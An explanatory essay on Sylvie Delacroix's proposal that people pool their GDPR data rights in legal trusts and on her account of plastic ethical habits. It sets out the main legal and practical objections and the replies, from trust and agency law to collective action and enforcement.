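# Sylvie Delacroix on data trusts and habit: the main objections and the replies

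## What Delacroix proposes about data and habit

Sylvie Delacroix is a legal philosopher who holds the Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law at King's College London and directs its Centre for Data Futures. She is best known for two ideas. The first is that people should pool their legal rights over personal data in trusts run by loyal trustees. The second is that ethical life rests largely on habits, and that these habits support it well only while they can still change.

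The idea of data trusts comes from Delacroix's work with Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge who suggested them in a 2016 newspaper article. The two set out the legal design in 2019. Delacroix develops her argument about habit throughout her 2022 book and returns to data trusts in the last chapter.

### Trusts and trustees

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one party holds a right for the benefit of others. Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), trace it to 14th-century England and to landowners who had transferred the title to their land before leaving on crusade. If the new holder refused to give the land back, the common law courts had no remedy, because the title had changed hands. A separate court, the court of equity, provided a remedy.

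A settlor sets up a trust and puts a right into it. The trustee must hold that right for the beneficiaries. When a grandmother leaves money with a solicitor to manage for her grandson until he grows up, she is the settlor, the solicitor is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary. In a data trust, the same person is usually both settlor and beneficiary.

Trustees owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, meaning undivided loyalty. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of care, which only requires people to take reasonable steps to avoid harm they could have foreseen. A trustee may draw a fee but may not otherwise profit from the trust, or let personal interests conflict with those of the beneficiaries. If the beneficiaries sue, the burden of proof is on the trustee to show loyal and prudent conduct. A court can also step in to enforce the trust.

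### From leaked data to pooled rights

Delacroix and Lawrence start from the fact that people give off data all day, mostly without noticing. Each item is trivial, but over the years they add up to a detailed picture of a person, and organisations keep making small decisions based on it. Someone who is refused a mortgage can challenge the refusal, but nobody will challenge each of ten thousand minor decisions, although together these may do more to shape a life. Delacroix and Lawrence call this a cumulative vulnerability. They most fear that people will lose their partial control over how others see them, because their recorded past will determine it.

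Delacroix and Lawrence think that the familiar proposal to let people own their data is unlikely to give them the control its supporters want. They compare rights over data to the rights of someone whose land borders a river. Neighbours upstream and downstream also have claims on the water, and the public interest can limit everyone's use of it. Owners also have to keep watch over their property, and few people have the time or know-how to do this for their data. Money also does little to repair the harm done through people's data.

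Individual consent fails for similar reasons. In practice, users can only accept or reject terms that a company has written, and those who depend on a service will accept new terms rather than lose it. Data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, may never deal with the people whose information they trade.

Regulation helps, and Delacroix and Lawrence want to build on it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, calls the person whom data are about the data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data the data controller. It gives data subjects several rights against controllers:

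| Right | What the data subject can demand | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | A copy of the data held about them | The controller has a month to reply and may choose the format |
| Portability | Data in a machine-readable form that they can take elsewhere | Covers only data that the person provided, actively or passively, and that the controller processes under consent or a contract |
| Erasure | Deletion of the data | Applies in certain circumstances only; a controller's overriding legitimate interest can defeat it |

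Few people use these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study by René Mahieu and colleagues in which some large organisations reported that they had never received an access request, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years. Making a request takes a lot of work, and one person's request changes little.

Delacroix and Lawrence propose that people pool their data rights in a trust. The trustees would exercise these rights for the members and negotiate with data controllers over their use of the data. A trust with many members could press for terms that no member could get alone. The freehold land societies of the 19th century are a precedent, as they helped poor people acquire the land they needed to vote.

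The trustees have to be independent of the companies that collect the data. Jack Balkin, an American constitutional lawyer, had suggested encouraging those companies to accept fiduciary duties towards their own users. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company cannot be wholly loyal to its users while it also owes its shareholders the greatest possible return on those users' data. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

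They also want many trusts, since people differ in how much risk they will accept and how they want their data used. One trust might open its members' data to research that benefits the public, another might seek the best price, and a third might share as little as possible. Members could switch when their views changed. For such a market to work, new trusts must be easy to set up and the data must be secure. Trustees must also be able to move data to organisations they approve of and withdraw it from others, so portability and erasure are very important to the scheme. A trust could leave the data where it is already stored and manage only the terms of use.

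### One member's route through a trust

Delacroix and Lawrence use loyalty cards as one example. Suppose a shopper has cards for two supermarkets, which together hold a fair record of what her household eats. Medical researchers would like that record because people who report their own diets tend to skew their answers towards what they think they should eat. But the terms she accepted when she took out the cards did not mention medical research, so the supermarkets cannot simply give researchers the record.

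She looks through the available trusts and joins one whose terms allow medical research on loyalty card data under set conditions, such as that only health professionals may see the data. She can do this in her own time. In their companion case on medical data, Delacroix and Lawrence point out that patients now often face such choices while waiting for diagnosis of a possibly serious disease.

The trustees then use the right to portability to obtain purchase records from both supermarkets for her and the other members. A research team that wants the data negotiates with the trustees, who already have the members' agreement and can insist on better safeguards than the law requires. The trustees can also check afterwards that the team has kept to those safeguards. If one of the supermarkets starts to use purchase records in a way the trust's terms forbid, the trustees can object and, if necessary,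 demand erasure for every member at once. If the shopper later decides she would rather share nothing, she moves to a more cautious trust.

Delacroix and Lawrence accept that in 2019 people could not hand their rights of access, portability and erasure to a trustee without new legislation. The argument over whether data rights can be held on trust begins with this limit.

### Two meanings of "data trust"

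The term "data trust" also has a looser use. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that works to widen access to data, had found several conflicting definitions. Hardinges's *Data trusts in 2020* recounts that in October 2018 the ODI settled on its own working definition, "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". The ODI's *Defining a data trust* explains that the aim was to stop people misunderstanding each other.

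That wording does not require a legal trust or any data subjects. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported on three pilots that the ODI ran with the UK government until March 2019. In one, the ODI worked with the conservation network WILDLABS on sharing video and audio recorded in the wild, with the long-term aim of reducing illegal trade. Recordings of animals may well need careful stewardship, even though animals have no data rights to pool.

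The ODI has also used tighter wording in *What is a data trust*, which describes "independent, fiduciary stewardship" and a duty of undivided loyalty much like the one in trust law. This is closer to Delacroix's sense but still differs from it, because the party that authorises another to make decisions about data could be a company. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, is closer still. It describes individuals or groups who pool resources and task an independent trustee with managing them for the members' benefit.

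Delacroix and Lawrence insist that their data trusts are true legal trusts, created from the bottom up by people who decide to pool their data rights. They see a use for the looser frameworks that help organisations share data responsibly, but doubt that these have much in common with a legal trust. An objection to one kind therefore may not apply to the other. For example, the lack of trust law in the wildlife pilot does not show that pooled data rights cannot form a trust.

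### Habits that can still change

In *Habitual Ethics?*, Delacroix (2022) asks whether acting well can ever be a matter of habit. She thinks the many philosophers who would say no take too limited a view of habit. They would say no because ethics seems to begin when a person steps back from the usual way of doing things and asks how to live.

On her account, a habit forms when someone repeats a pattern of behaviour or thought until it escapes awareness, at least for a moment. Her example is a person who resolves to jog at seven every morning. For weeks this takes willpower, so it is not yet a habit. It has become one when, one day, the jogger is standing on the pavement in running gear, having forgotten a video call that starts in five minutes. The pattern must escape awareness for a habit to form, but it need not remain outside awareness. People can notice an existing habit, think about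 it and change it, as many did with handshakes during the pandemic.

Habits in this sense range from tics, which a person hardly controls, to practices that people acquire on purpose and go on adjusting, such as playing the piano. A pianist who had to think about each finger could attend to nothing else, but once the movements are habitual, the pianist can think about the music. Habit supports deliberation here, and Delacroix finds the same in skilled work. She cites a study of neonatal intensive care nurses who had developed a sense, through experience, that let them detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. She calls this kind of intelligence pre-reflective, meaning that it works before or without conscious thought.

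The support lasts only while the habit stays plastic, which for Delacroix means that it can adapt and come back under conscious control when needed. The pianist must be able to think about a practised passage again and play it differently. Ethical habits must adjust not only to new circumstances but also to the discovery that one's aims, or one's idea of oneself, were wrong. On this view, the question of how to live has no final answer, and people whose habits have become rigid can no longer really ask it. A doctor or judge who has seen many similar cases may follow the routine and miss what is different about the person in the room.

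Delacroix and colleagues in medicine, psychology and computer science put 64 general practitioners and trainees through a virtual reality consultation in which a man with a serious heart condition wanted advice about surgery while behaving aggressively towards his young son. The team varied how obvious the aggression was and how hard the specialists' letters were to read. A panel of ten then judged from the doctors' notes how well they had picked up the risk to the child. Experience made no significant difference, but doctors who were less stressed, less neurotic, more agreeable and more extroverted did better. Delacroix had not expected this, but she takes it to fit her view that breaking a habit, in this case the habit of concentrating on the medical problem, is emotionally demanding. The fit is loose, because the team measured personality and stress, not habit itself.

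### Where the two ideas meet

People form habits in surroundings that they also help to shape, and Delacroix argues that online platforms break this two-way influence. A platform infers a user's traits from past behaviour and selects content to match, usually to keep the user engaged. Delacroix imagines a woman whose acquaintance has been burgled. The platform shows the woman crime reports and alarm adverts, then related political content and new contacts. The woman buys an alarm. Months later she has new friends and new politics, and is campaigning for random identity checks in the streets. When she learns that the adverts were manipulative, she does not mind, because she endorses the person she has become.

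Delacroix thinks the problem is that the woman's surroundings now confirm a fixed version of her, and that the alarm is a distraction from this. Her habits harden because she can't alter those surroundings or try out being someone else. The 2019 article had already raised the concern that a recorded past would fix a person's identity, and the book adds an account of how that happens.

Delacroix would like users to help shape such systems. One of her proposals, ensemble contestability, would let groups of users compare and challenge the outputs of differently trained systems, but she considers it implausible on today's social media platforms because their owners hold too much power. Since that power depends on collecting personal data, she turns to data trusts, in which trustees hold the pooled rights of many users. The trustees could obtain better terms from a platform and give its users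 some say over the system that shapes their habits.

She expects membership to change people's habits as well. The present arrangements train users to be passive, and her example is clicking away yet another consent pop-up. In a data trust they would at least have to choose between sets of terms. Some members would leave everything to the trustees, while others would run their trust much like a cooperative and argue regularly over what their data should be for. Delacroix values this arguing and experimenting in its own right, because it gives people practice in questioning arrangements they would otherwise take for granted.

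## Whether data rights can be held on trust

A trustee must have something to hold on trust, and lawyers disagree about whether data qualifies. In an April 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and the law firms BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons argued that nobody can hold data on trust because the law does not treat data as property. IFC Review's *Data trusts in Guernsey* quotes them calling this the "key disadvantage" of a traditional trust. They preferred a contract or a company. The ODI agreed and, as Pinsent Masons reported, called UK trust law "inappropriate" for data trusts. The legal report drew on the ODI's three pilots, so it concerned organisations that share data sets, not people who pool their rights.

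Delacroix and Lawrence's article came out later that year, so Reed and the law firms were not responding to it. But their claim covered every legal system that has trusts. If they were right, the article's proposal would fail too.

Delacroix and Lawrence quote the report's claim and consider possible reasons for it. Data are intangible, but so are bank accounts, which trustees routinely hold. Data are also easy to copy, which makes it hard to keep others from using them, but the same is true of the inventions and texts behind intellectual property rights, and trustees hold those rights too. They think the claim most likely rests on the view that data cannot give rise to property rights, since the report cites an English case in which the court declined to treat the confidential contents of an exam paper as property. They add a more recent case, from 2014, in which Lord Justice Floyd distinguished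 the information in a database from the physical medium that stores it and from the rights it gives rise to. He said that the medium and the rights count as property, but that the information never has.

Delacroix and Lawrence argue that a trustee always holds a right. Even a trustee of land holds a right to the land, not the soil itself. A data trust would hold its members' rights under the GDPR, so it would not matter whether the data were property. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that some rights, such as the right to vote or a licence to practise dentistry, do not belong in a trust because they are bound up with the person who has them. But they see no obvious public policy reason to treat data rights this way.

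### The solicitor's client account

Ben McFarlane, a trusts lawyer, gave a fuller version of this argument in *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, published on the Oxford Law Blogs in October 2019. Delacroix and Lawrence thank him for comments on their article and quote a textbook he co-wrote, so he is not a wholly independent source.

His main example is the account in which a solicitor keeps clients' money. Suppose a client who is buying a house pays her solicitor the purchase price, and he puts it in this account. He then has a claim against the bank, which must pay him that sum when he asks, but he does not own any particular banknotes in its vault. If the bank pays some of its money to a stranger, the solicitor has no claim against the stranger. Yet English lawyers accept that he holds his claim against the bank on trust for the client, so the client has a right over the solicitor's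 right.

A data trust would have the same structure, with the supermarket in place of the bank and the right to demand purchase records in place of the right to demand payment. The trustee would hold the right to demand the records, and the shopper would have a right over how the trustee used it.

McFarlane argues more broadly that lawyers use the word "property" to answer several different questions. For example, English courts do not treat a contractual right to receive £100 as property when deciding whether an outsider who interferes with it is liable even without fault, but they do when deciding whether someone can hold it on trust. The considerations differ because liability without fault restricts what everybody else may do. So a ruling that data are not property for one purpose does not show that a data trust is impossible.

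Lau, Penner and Wong (2019), in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*, also reject the ODI report's conclusion. They agree that information is not property, and add that people do not really transfer digital files. When Alice emails Bob a file, his computer makes a new copy and hers stays where it was. But a trustee can hold a right of access to files. In their main example, a phone company and a transport operator give a trustee contractual access to their data sets, so that the trustee can have apps built from the combined data and the companies can share the profits.

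The ODI report was therefore right about information but wrong to infer that trust law had no use here. However, Lau and his colleagues chose an easy case. Two companies can write a contract that creates whatever access rights they like and lets the trustee pass them on. A shopper cannot change the statute that gives her GDPR rights.

### Liberties, purposes and a "big if"

McFarlane concedes three limits, one of which concerns liberties. A person is free to walk down the street because nobody has a right to stop her, and McFarlane doubts that anyone could hold such a purely negative freedom on trust. This limit has little effect on data trusts. A shopper's freedom to tell a researcher what she eats is a liberty of this kind, but her right to obtain records from the supermarket matches a duty that the supermarket owes her, so it passes McFarlane's test.

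Another limit is that English law accepts a trust for a purpose, rather than for beneficiaries, only if the purpose is charitable. Delacroix and Lawrence's trusts have their members as beneficiaries, but the rule would apply if, say, trustees could use the data only for medical research. McFarlane suggests setting up such a trust under the law of a place that allows private purpose trusts, such as the Cayman Islands, and relying on an international convention to make English courts recognise it.

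Going that far may be unnecessary. As Lau and colleagues explain, useful research counts as a charitable purpose if the trustees make the results public, even if some readers then make money from them. They use this to answer another objection in the ODI report, that trustees must serve their beneficiaries and not the wider public. But a charitable trust has no individual beneficiaries who can sue. The Attorney General or a charity regulator enforces it, so the people whose data it uses would lose the direct power over their trustee that attracted Delacroix and Lawrence to trust law.

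The ODI report also raised the concern that firms would refuse to act as trustees because trustees are not allowed to profit. Lau and colleagues reply that a trustee can be one of the beneficiaries, and that the law forbids only unauthorised profit. Delacroix and Lawrence hardly need this reply, since they want trustees who have no stake in the data.

McFarlane's most important concession is that trustees could assert the rights of many people together, much as a bond trustee acts for all the investors who have lent to a company. This would work only if those people can assign their GDPR rights to a trustee, which he calls "a big 'if'".

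### Assignment and mandate

The shopper can let a trustee use her right to portability in two ways. If she assigns the right, the trustee becomes its holder and demands the records in the trustee's own name. If she gives a mandate, she remains the holder and the trustee makes the demand for her, as a lawyer might. Delacroix and Lawrence do not distinguish between the two. They write that their proposal depends on "assigning" data rights, then discuss whether they are "mandatable".

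Delacroix and Lawrence concluded in 2019 that the rights they most needed for data trusts could not be held on trust. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people mandate certain non-profit bodies to lodge complaints and go to court for them, but it does not mention access, portability or erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence thought that a national law to fill this gap would be compatible with EU law, since it would not change what controllers have to do. They also noted that the company or contract favoured in the ODI report would have the same problem, because it too needs a third party to exercise people's rights.

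English law may offer a way round a ban on assignment. In a case about the boxing promoter Don King, the Court of Appeal held that someone could declare a trust over contractual rights that he could not assign. The textbook passage that Delacroix and Lawrence quote relies on this case. But Lau and colleagues think the decision poorly reasoned, because the court could simply have found a trust over the money the contracts earned. They also call such a right a "flawed" trust asset, since only its original holder can be the trustee. This is a serious problem for a data trust, because each shopper could declare herself trustee of her own right to portability but could not transfer it to an independent trustee.

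Delacroix later contributed to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), a report written with the UK's AI Council. Its definition of a data trust, as the University of Birmingham relays it, lets people pool either their data rights or "the beneficial interest in those rights". A member who pooled only the beneficial interest would presumably remain the legal holder of the right but have to use it for the trust. That might get round a ban on assignment, but the trustee would depend on the member whenever a controller insisted on dealing with the legal holder.

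EU legislation has made assignment look less likely. The Data Governance Act regulates intermediaries that help people and firms share data. In recital 24 of its 2020 draft, the European Commission wrote that only individuals can exercise their GDPR rights and that they cannot confer or delegate those rights to a data cooperative. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding rules. The final Act has milder wording, which describes these as personal rights that the data subject cannot waive. This leaves room for a mandate but is hard to reconcile with a permanent assignment, because permanently signing away a right comes close to waiving it.

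The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme that Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, had objected to the draft, arguing in its *Response to the consultation on the Data Governance Act* that a data trust "need not require the transfer of rights" and that members could keep the power to take their rights out again. This deals with the worry that people would lose their rights for ever, but not with the draft's refusal to allow delegation. It also creates a problem, because on McFarlane's account a trust exists only if the trustee holds some specific right. If the members transfer nothing, it is unclear what the trustee of a data trust holds.

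In *Intermediating data rights exercises*, Giannopoulou, Delacroix and two colleagues (2022) settle for mandates, a different position from the one Delacroix took in 2019. They argue that people can already mandate others to exercise their data rights, and that the rights remain inalienable when they do so. They say contract law and fiduciary duties, which many countries have in some form, could govern the arrangement, but they also want strong institutional safeguards because people are vulnerable to the intermediary as well as to the controller.

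### What members lose if the trustee is only an agent

The duty of loyalty would mostly remain, since English law usually makes agents fiduciaries too. The bigger loss would be the trustee's power over the data controller. A supermarket that received ten thousand requests from an agent could ask for proof of each mandate. It could also offer members a discount directly if they dropped their requests, which would be pointless if the trustee alone held the rights. Members could also revoke their mandates at any time, but this is a smaller loss because Delacroix and Lawrence always wanted members to be free to leave.

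Members would also lose some protection from the courts, because an agent who holds nothing on trust is not subject to a court's power to supervise trustees and step in on the beneficiaries' behalf. Delacroix and Lawrence argue that a contract or company cannot easily reproduce that power.

A mixed arrangement could recover much of this. Lau and his colleagues describe a solicitor who holds a house buyer's money as both a trustee, holding the account for the client, and an agent, having agreed to follow the client's instructions. A data trustee could likewise request records as the members' agent, then hold on trust any contractual rights that resulted, such as a research team's promise to keep to certain safeguards. Trustees routinely hold contractual rights of this kind. The result would be a true trust, but its trustee would not hold the pooled GDPR rights that Delacroix and Lawrence had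 in mind.

### The law in 2026

The Data Governance Act has applied since 24 September 2023, according to Wheeler and Gerritsen (2025). An intermediary must notify a regulator before it starts work. It can also ask the regulator to confirm that it follows the rules, and if the regulator does, it can use an official logo. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would move these rules into the Data Act, make registration voluntary, and no longer require a business to offer intermediary services through a separate legal entity. That separation gives intermediaries some independence from their parent companies, so Delacroix and Lawrence have reason to want it kept. The Omnibus was still a proposal in June 2026. Neither voluntary registration nor the end of the separate entity requirement would make a trustee the holder of anyone's GDPR rights.

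The UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, is considering whether to state directly if people can delegate their data rights. The government's *Data intermediaries* (2025) reports on 59 responses to a call for evidence. Most respondents found the law on intermediaries unclear, particularly about delegating rights such as access and portability. Some wanted intermediaries to have a fiduciary duty.

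The UK government's consultation *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026) followed in June 2026. The UK GDPR expressly lets people delegate complaints, court action and claims for compensation, but it has no such provision for access, erasure or portability. Controllers cite this gap when they turn intermediaries away. The lack of a provision does not prohibit delegation, however. The government accepts that the law can be read as already allowing it, and a group called Worker Info Exchange has made thousands of access requests for gig workers.

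One of the government's options is to amend the UK GDPR to make clear that people can delegate all these rights. This would supply much of the legislation that Delacroix and Lawrence asked for in 2019. But the government refers throughout to third parties who act on a person's behalf, which means a mandate. None of its options would settle whether people can assign their rights to a trustee.

### American law

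American critics disagree about how much of a problem property is for data trusts. João Marinotti, in *Data Types, Data Doubts & Data Trusts*, argues that American trust law does not allow general data trusts. "Data" can mean personal information, digital files, trade secrets or AI-generated content, and he thinks lawyers must first establish which of these a trustee can hold. He adds that if data trusts need new legislation, their supporters should compare them with all the other schemes it could create.

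Porcaro (2021), in *In trust, data*, sees fewer legal obstacles. He thinks a trustee can generally hold a specific database on a server, or a right to query a data source. The two positions are compatible, because Porcaro is discussing particular assets, while Marinotti objects to using a single legal device for everything called data.

Both write about data trusts in general, and Porcaro mentions Delacroix and Lawrence only in a footnote. Delacroix and Lawrence's reply to the ODI report, that the trustee holds rights and not data, would answer part of Marinotti's objection, but only where people have such rights. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that what a data trust can do in a country depends on the rights granted there. California, for example, gives consumers rights over their data and lets them appoint agents to make requests, but this is again a mandate. Marinotti's demand for a comparison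 is harder to answer, because Delacroix and Lawrence themselves said that they needed legislation. Houser and Bagby (2023) avoid the property question by building American data trusts out of bundles of contracts, with an independent fiduciary between people and technology companies.

Trust law, unlike contract law, lets a beneficiary claim the profit from a trustee's misuse of trust property without having suffered any harm. For example, if a trustee wrongly spends $10,000 of trust money on land and sells the land for $15,000, the beneficiary can claim the profit. Porcaro suggests making a researcher who receives a data set its trustee, so that if the researcher trained a forbidden model on the data, the beneficiary could claim the model. Members could not expect this remedy from an agent who held nothing on trust for them.

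He doubts, however, that trusts can protect communities from the misuse of personal data. He imagines patients with a chronic condition who pool their records and decide together how researchers may use them. A model trained on those records can make predictions about anyone with the same condition, including people who refused to join or had never heard of the scheme. Employers or insurers might then use the predictions against them, and the trustee has no duty to people outside the trust.

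Delacroix and Lawrence had discussed a narrower version of this problem. Because a person's genome also reveals things about relatives, they suggest a family trust in which someone entrusts genetic data for the benefit of children or other relatives. They do not claim to have solved the problem of shared data, but hope that trusts would give people a place to argue about it. A family trust works because the relatives can be named in advance, whereas nobody can list everyone who shares a medical condition, so Porcaro's objection stands.

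### Countries without trusts, and foundations

Most countries the GDPR covers have civil law systems, which did not develop the trust. Under German law, a person can own only physical objects, and Italian law poses a similar obstacle. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trusts already operate in some civil law countries and that others have offices that serve much the same purpose. They also think that McFarlane's analysis applies well outside England, because a right over another person's right does not depend on the old English division between courts of law and courts of equity.

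Quebec's civil law system has adopted the trust, but it is still unclear whether a Quebec trust could hold data rights. Lau and colleagues explain that such a trust can contain only rights that belong to a person's economic life, which excludes the right to vote. The rights of access and portability are hard to classify because they have economic value but also stem from a fundamental right to data protection.

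In *Fostering trustworthy data sharing*, Stalla-Bourdillon, Carmichael and Wintour prefer data foundations, based on the laws of Jersey and Guernsey, to trusts. Unlike an English trust, a foundation is a legal entity, so it can take on some of the liability that would otherwise fall on those who supply and use the data. A council runs the foundation, and an independent guardian makes sure the foundation keeps to its purposes. The guardian can have the power to veto the council's decisions. In England, a company limited by guarantee could copy most of this structure, but English law has no equivalent of the guardian, and the three writers are unsure whether a company's articles could create one.

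They have in mind organisations that pool data sets and have citizens represented on boards or panels, and they are not trying to refute Delacroix and Lawrence. A guardian watches over the foundation's purposes, whereas a trustee owes undivided loyalty to the members. To use its members' GDPR rights, a foundation would still need them to assign those rights or give it a mandate.

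## Whether data trusts can gain members, bargain and be enforced

Even if the law lets trustees use their members' data rights, a data trust would still have to attract members and get companies to do what it asks, and the members would need some way to keep the trustee honest. Most of the doubts on these points come from people who favour data trusts. Delacroix and Lawrence raise several in the last part of their 2019 article. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds more in its 2021 report and leaves many of them as open questions.

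### Why the first members gain little

An invented example shows the difficulty. A company has 1,000,000 users and earns £10 a year from each user's data. A trust asks the company to give up certain uses of the data, which would cost it £2 million a year. If the trust has 10,000 members and withdraws all their data, the company loses £100,000 a year, so refusing is far cheaper. The trust would need 200,000 members for refusing to cost the company as much as agreeing.

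Running the trust costs £500,000 a year. With 10,000 members that is £50 each, five times what the company earns from each of them, and with 200,000 members it is £2.50. Someone who joins early therefore pays a high fee and gets no better terms unless 190,000 more people follow. If the company eventually changes its practices for everyone, people who never joined also benefit. This is a collective action problem, because the group would gain if enough people joined but each person has too little reason to go first.

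The example also assumes that members can withdraw their data, which is not always true. Delacroix and Lawrence discuss credit reference agencies, which compile financial records for lenders. Anyone who wants a loan has to accept the agencies' terms. The right to portability does not apply to these records, and the agencies can usually refuse to erase them. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that a trust could use its members' right to information to make the agencies more open, and could speak for members when the agencies draft their terms. That would give members much less bargaining power than being able to take their data elsewhere.

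In one large real case, people did withdraw together. In May 2021 NHS Digital, which then looked after health data in England, announced a new system for collecting family doctors' records for research and planning. The system would treat patients as consenting unless they opted out. More than a million opted out within a month, and NHS Digital put the scheme on hold. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) recounts the case and treats it as an exception to the general view that data subjects can rarely bargain.

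The case supports Delacroix and Lawrence's belief that many refusals together have influence. But the patients did not need a data trust, because they had a simple opt-out. The scheme covered 55 million people, according to GPAI, so only about 2% had left. In the invented example, losing 2% of users would cost the company £200,000, and it would carry on. The protest was probably a greater threat to a public health service that depends on patients' goodwill than the gap in its data was.

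### What a company can learn from everyone else

Withdrawing a member's data may not cost the company the full £10 either, because the company can predict a lot about members from data on similar people. *Too Much Data*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors, analyses this effect in data markets in general, not in data trusts. When other people's data already reveal a lot about someone, that person has less left to protect and will accept a lower price for the rest. The price of data falls, and people share more than is good for them as a group.

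If such predictions let the company in the example keep half the value of each member's data, each withdrawal costs it only £5, and the trust needs 400,000 members instead of 200,000. The effect should weaken as the trust grows, because the company has fewer people left to learn from, but a modest sample is often enough to find a common pattern.

Delacroix and Lawrence's article has no direct reply to this objection, but it does present data trusts as an addition to regulation. A legal limit on what companies may infer would protect both members and non-members. A trust could campaign for such a limit but could not impose it by withdrawing data.

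### Enrolling people by default

Delacroix and Lawrence expect few people to sign up unprompted. The risks are hard to grasp even for someone who takes an interest and knows about computers. If only the well informed join, trusts will mainly help those who need them least. The same worry came up at a workshop Delacroix co-organised, according to the workshop note, *Data Trusts* (2019), from the Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum.

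Delacroix and Lawrence's mildest remedy is to require large data controllers to tell users that trusts exist. Their boldest is to place everyone who makes no choice in a publicly funded default trust, and to keep reminding them that they can move. They compare this to default pensions, which exist because people cannot make an informed decision about a long-term risk they poorly understand. They urge great caution, however, and say the default trust should be very easy to leave and regularly reviewed to check that it serves its members.

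Default enrolment would produce 200,000 members at once, but it fits badly with the rest of the proposal. Trustees get their mandate from people who decide to give it, so a default trust would need a law that let trustees act without one. Delacroix also hopes that choosing a trust will break people's habit of clicking through whatever appears on the screen, and people enrolled by default would not have made that choice. The NHS scheme is a further reason for caution because it also treated people who said nothing as having consented.

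Having many competing trusts makes it harder for each to gain a large membership. If ten trusts with different terms divided the million users equally, each would have 100,000 members and none could sway the company on its own. The Ada Lovelace Institute presumes that a trust works best with a large membership, and asks whether this would create network effects, with the biggest trust attracting more members because of its size. Delacroix and Lawrence say that trusts with compatible terms could share data, and that specialised trusts would want to negotiate with general ones. Ten trusts might then make a joint demand, but only for terms that the members of all ten could accept.

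An organisation can also avoid the collective action problem by offering each member something useful straight away. GPAI describes Driver's Seat, a driver-owned cooperative that analyses its members' data to help them work more effectively. Drivers can benefit before the cooperative has won a concession from any company. The Ada Lovelace Institute imagines something similar for trusts, which people might pay to handle their dealings with services that collect a lot of data and to give them peace of mind. Bargaining power could then build up as a by-product.

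### Leaving, and data about several people

Members must be free to leave, but it is often unclear what they can take with them. For example, a smart appliance in a shared flat collects data about everyone who lives there. Delacroix and Lawrence ask what a trust owes a departing member when none of the data relate to that person alone. They reply that data controllers already face this question and that each trust can set its own rules. Whoever drafts those rules must then choose between letting one flatmate erase the shared record for everyone and keeping some of the departing member's data.

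A similar problem comes up when people join, because the data they bring may not be theirs to give. Someone with a doorbell camera, for example, could pool a record of the neighbours' comings and goings. Delacroix and Lawrence want trustees to check for this, and suggest making the check a professional duty of trustees or a condition of certification.

Trusts could also make it easier to trace data back to people. iPhones, for example, keep changing the identifier they broadcast, which makes them harder to track. To exercise rights over such data, a trust would first have to work out whose they were. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trusts could use differential privacy, a set of techniques that add random noise to results to hide whether a particular person's data went into them. This would protect members when a trust releases statistics, but would not help the trust find out which records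 belong to them.

Research data are even harder to withdraw. The GDPR lets researchers refuse erasure if it would seriously impair their research. A member who quits a medical research trust halfway through a study may therefore have to leave her data in the study.

### When a company refuses

When a request for purchase records is complex, the supermarket can take three months to reply instead of one. If it refuses, the shopper can complain to the national data protection authority or take the supermarket to court. If the authority tells her nothing about her complaint for three months, she can take the authority to court as well. The GDPR itself sets no deadline for a final decision.

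Article 80 of the GDPR covers complaints and court action, so a trustee may have a stronger legal basis for these than for making the original request. But the article only allows non-profit bodies to act if they work in the public interest to protect data rights, and a trust that sought the best price for its members' data would have trouble qualifying.

Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study by Mahieu and colleagues, who found that a substantial proportion of organisations did not comply with access requests, and that some released data only after a second request. Few individuals will keep writing to a supermarket for months, but a trustee with staff could do it for thousands of members.

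A trust that reacts to events would need far quicker answers. Delacroix and Lawrence would like computers to handle requests in milliseconds, without human involvement. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to Open Banking as a possible model, in which banks let other firms retrieve a customer's data through a secure interface without the customer handing over a password. A trustee cannot build such an interface alone, because the companies that hold the data would have to provide their side of it.

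Erasure may also come too late. If a company has already trained a model on members' purchase records, deleting the records does not change the model. The right to erasure covers only personal data. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that sufficiently aggregated and anonymised data are no longer personal, and that the profiles a company derives from data typically count as its intellectual property. On that reasoning, a trust could demand changes to a trained model only if the model still contained personal data.

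In the institute's example from education, a pupil has a right to take her homework and test answers elsewhere, but the provider of the learning software may claim rights over its conclusions about how she learns best. The institute wants trustees to negotiate case by case which data the pupil can take. Settling this before they release any data would be safer, with a contract that obliges the recipient to retrain or delete its models if the trust withdraws. Such a contract would work with a research team that needs the trust's data, but would do little against a platform that collected the data itself.

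Developers of generative AI train their models on huge amounts of material that people published for other reasons. Delacroix has since discussed this data in *Sustainable data rivers?*, whose title recalls the 2019 comparison between rights over data and rights over a river. The concern has widened from what a company knows about one person to whether the supply of training data can last. Data rights are a poor tool for protecting that supply, because much of the material contains no personal data and one contributor's withdrawal makes no noticeable difference. Organised contributors might have more success bargaining over what they will write or record in future, since developers need new material to keep their models up to date.

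### Who keeps the trustee honest

Putting the burden of proof on the trustee helps members only if someone notices disloyalty and sues. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks how members would spot a fault in a complicated data deal, particularly if their data were spread over several trusts. Two trusts might each release a data set that is harmless alone but harmful when combined with the other, and it is unclear which trustee, if either, would be at fault.

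The collective action problem also returns inside the trust. In the invented example, a trustee who gave away the members' data for nothing would cost each member about £10 a year. Nobody would go to court over that, and courts supervise trustees only when someone brings a case.

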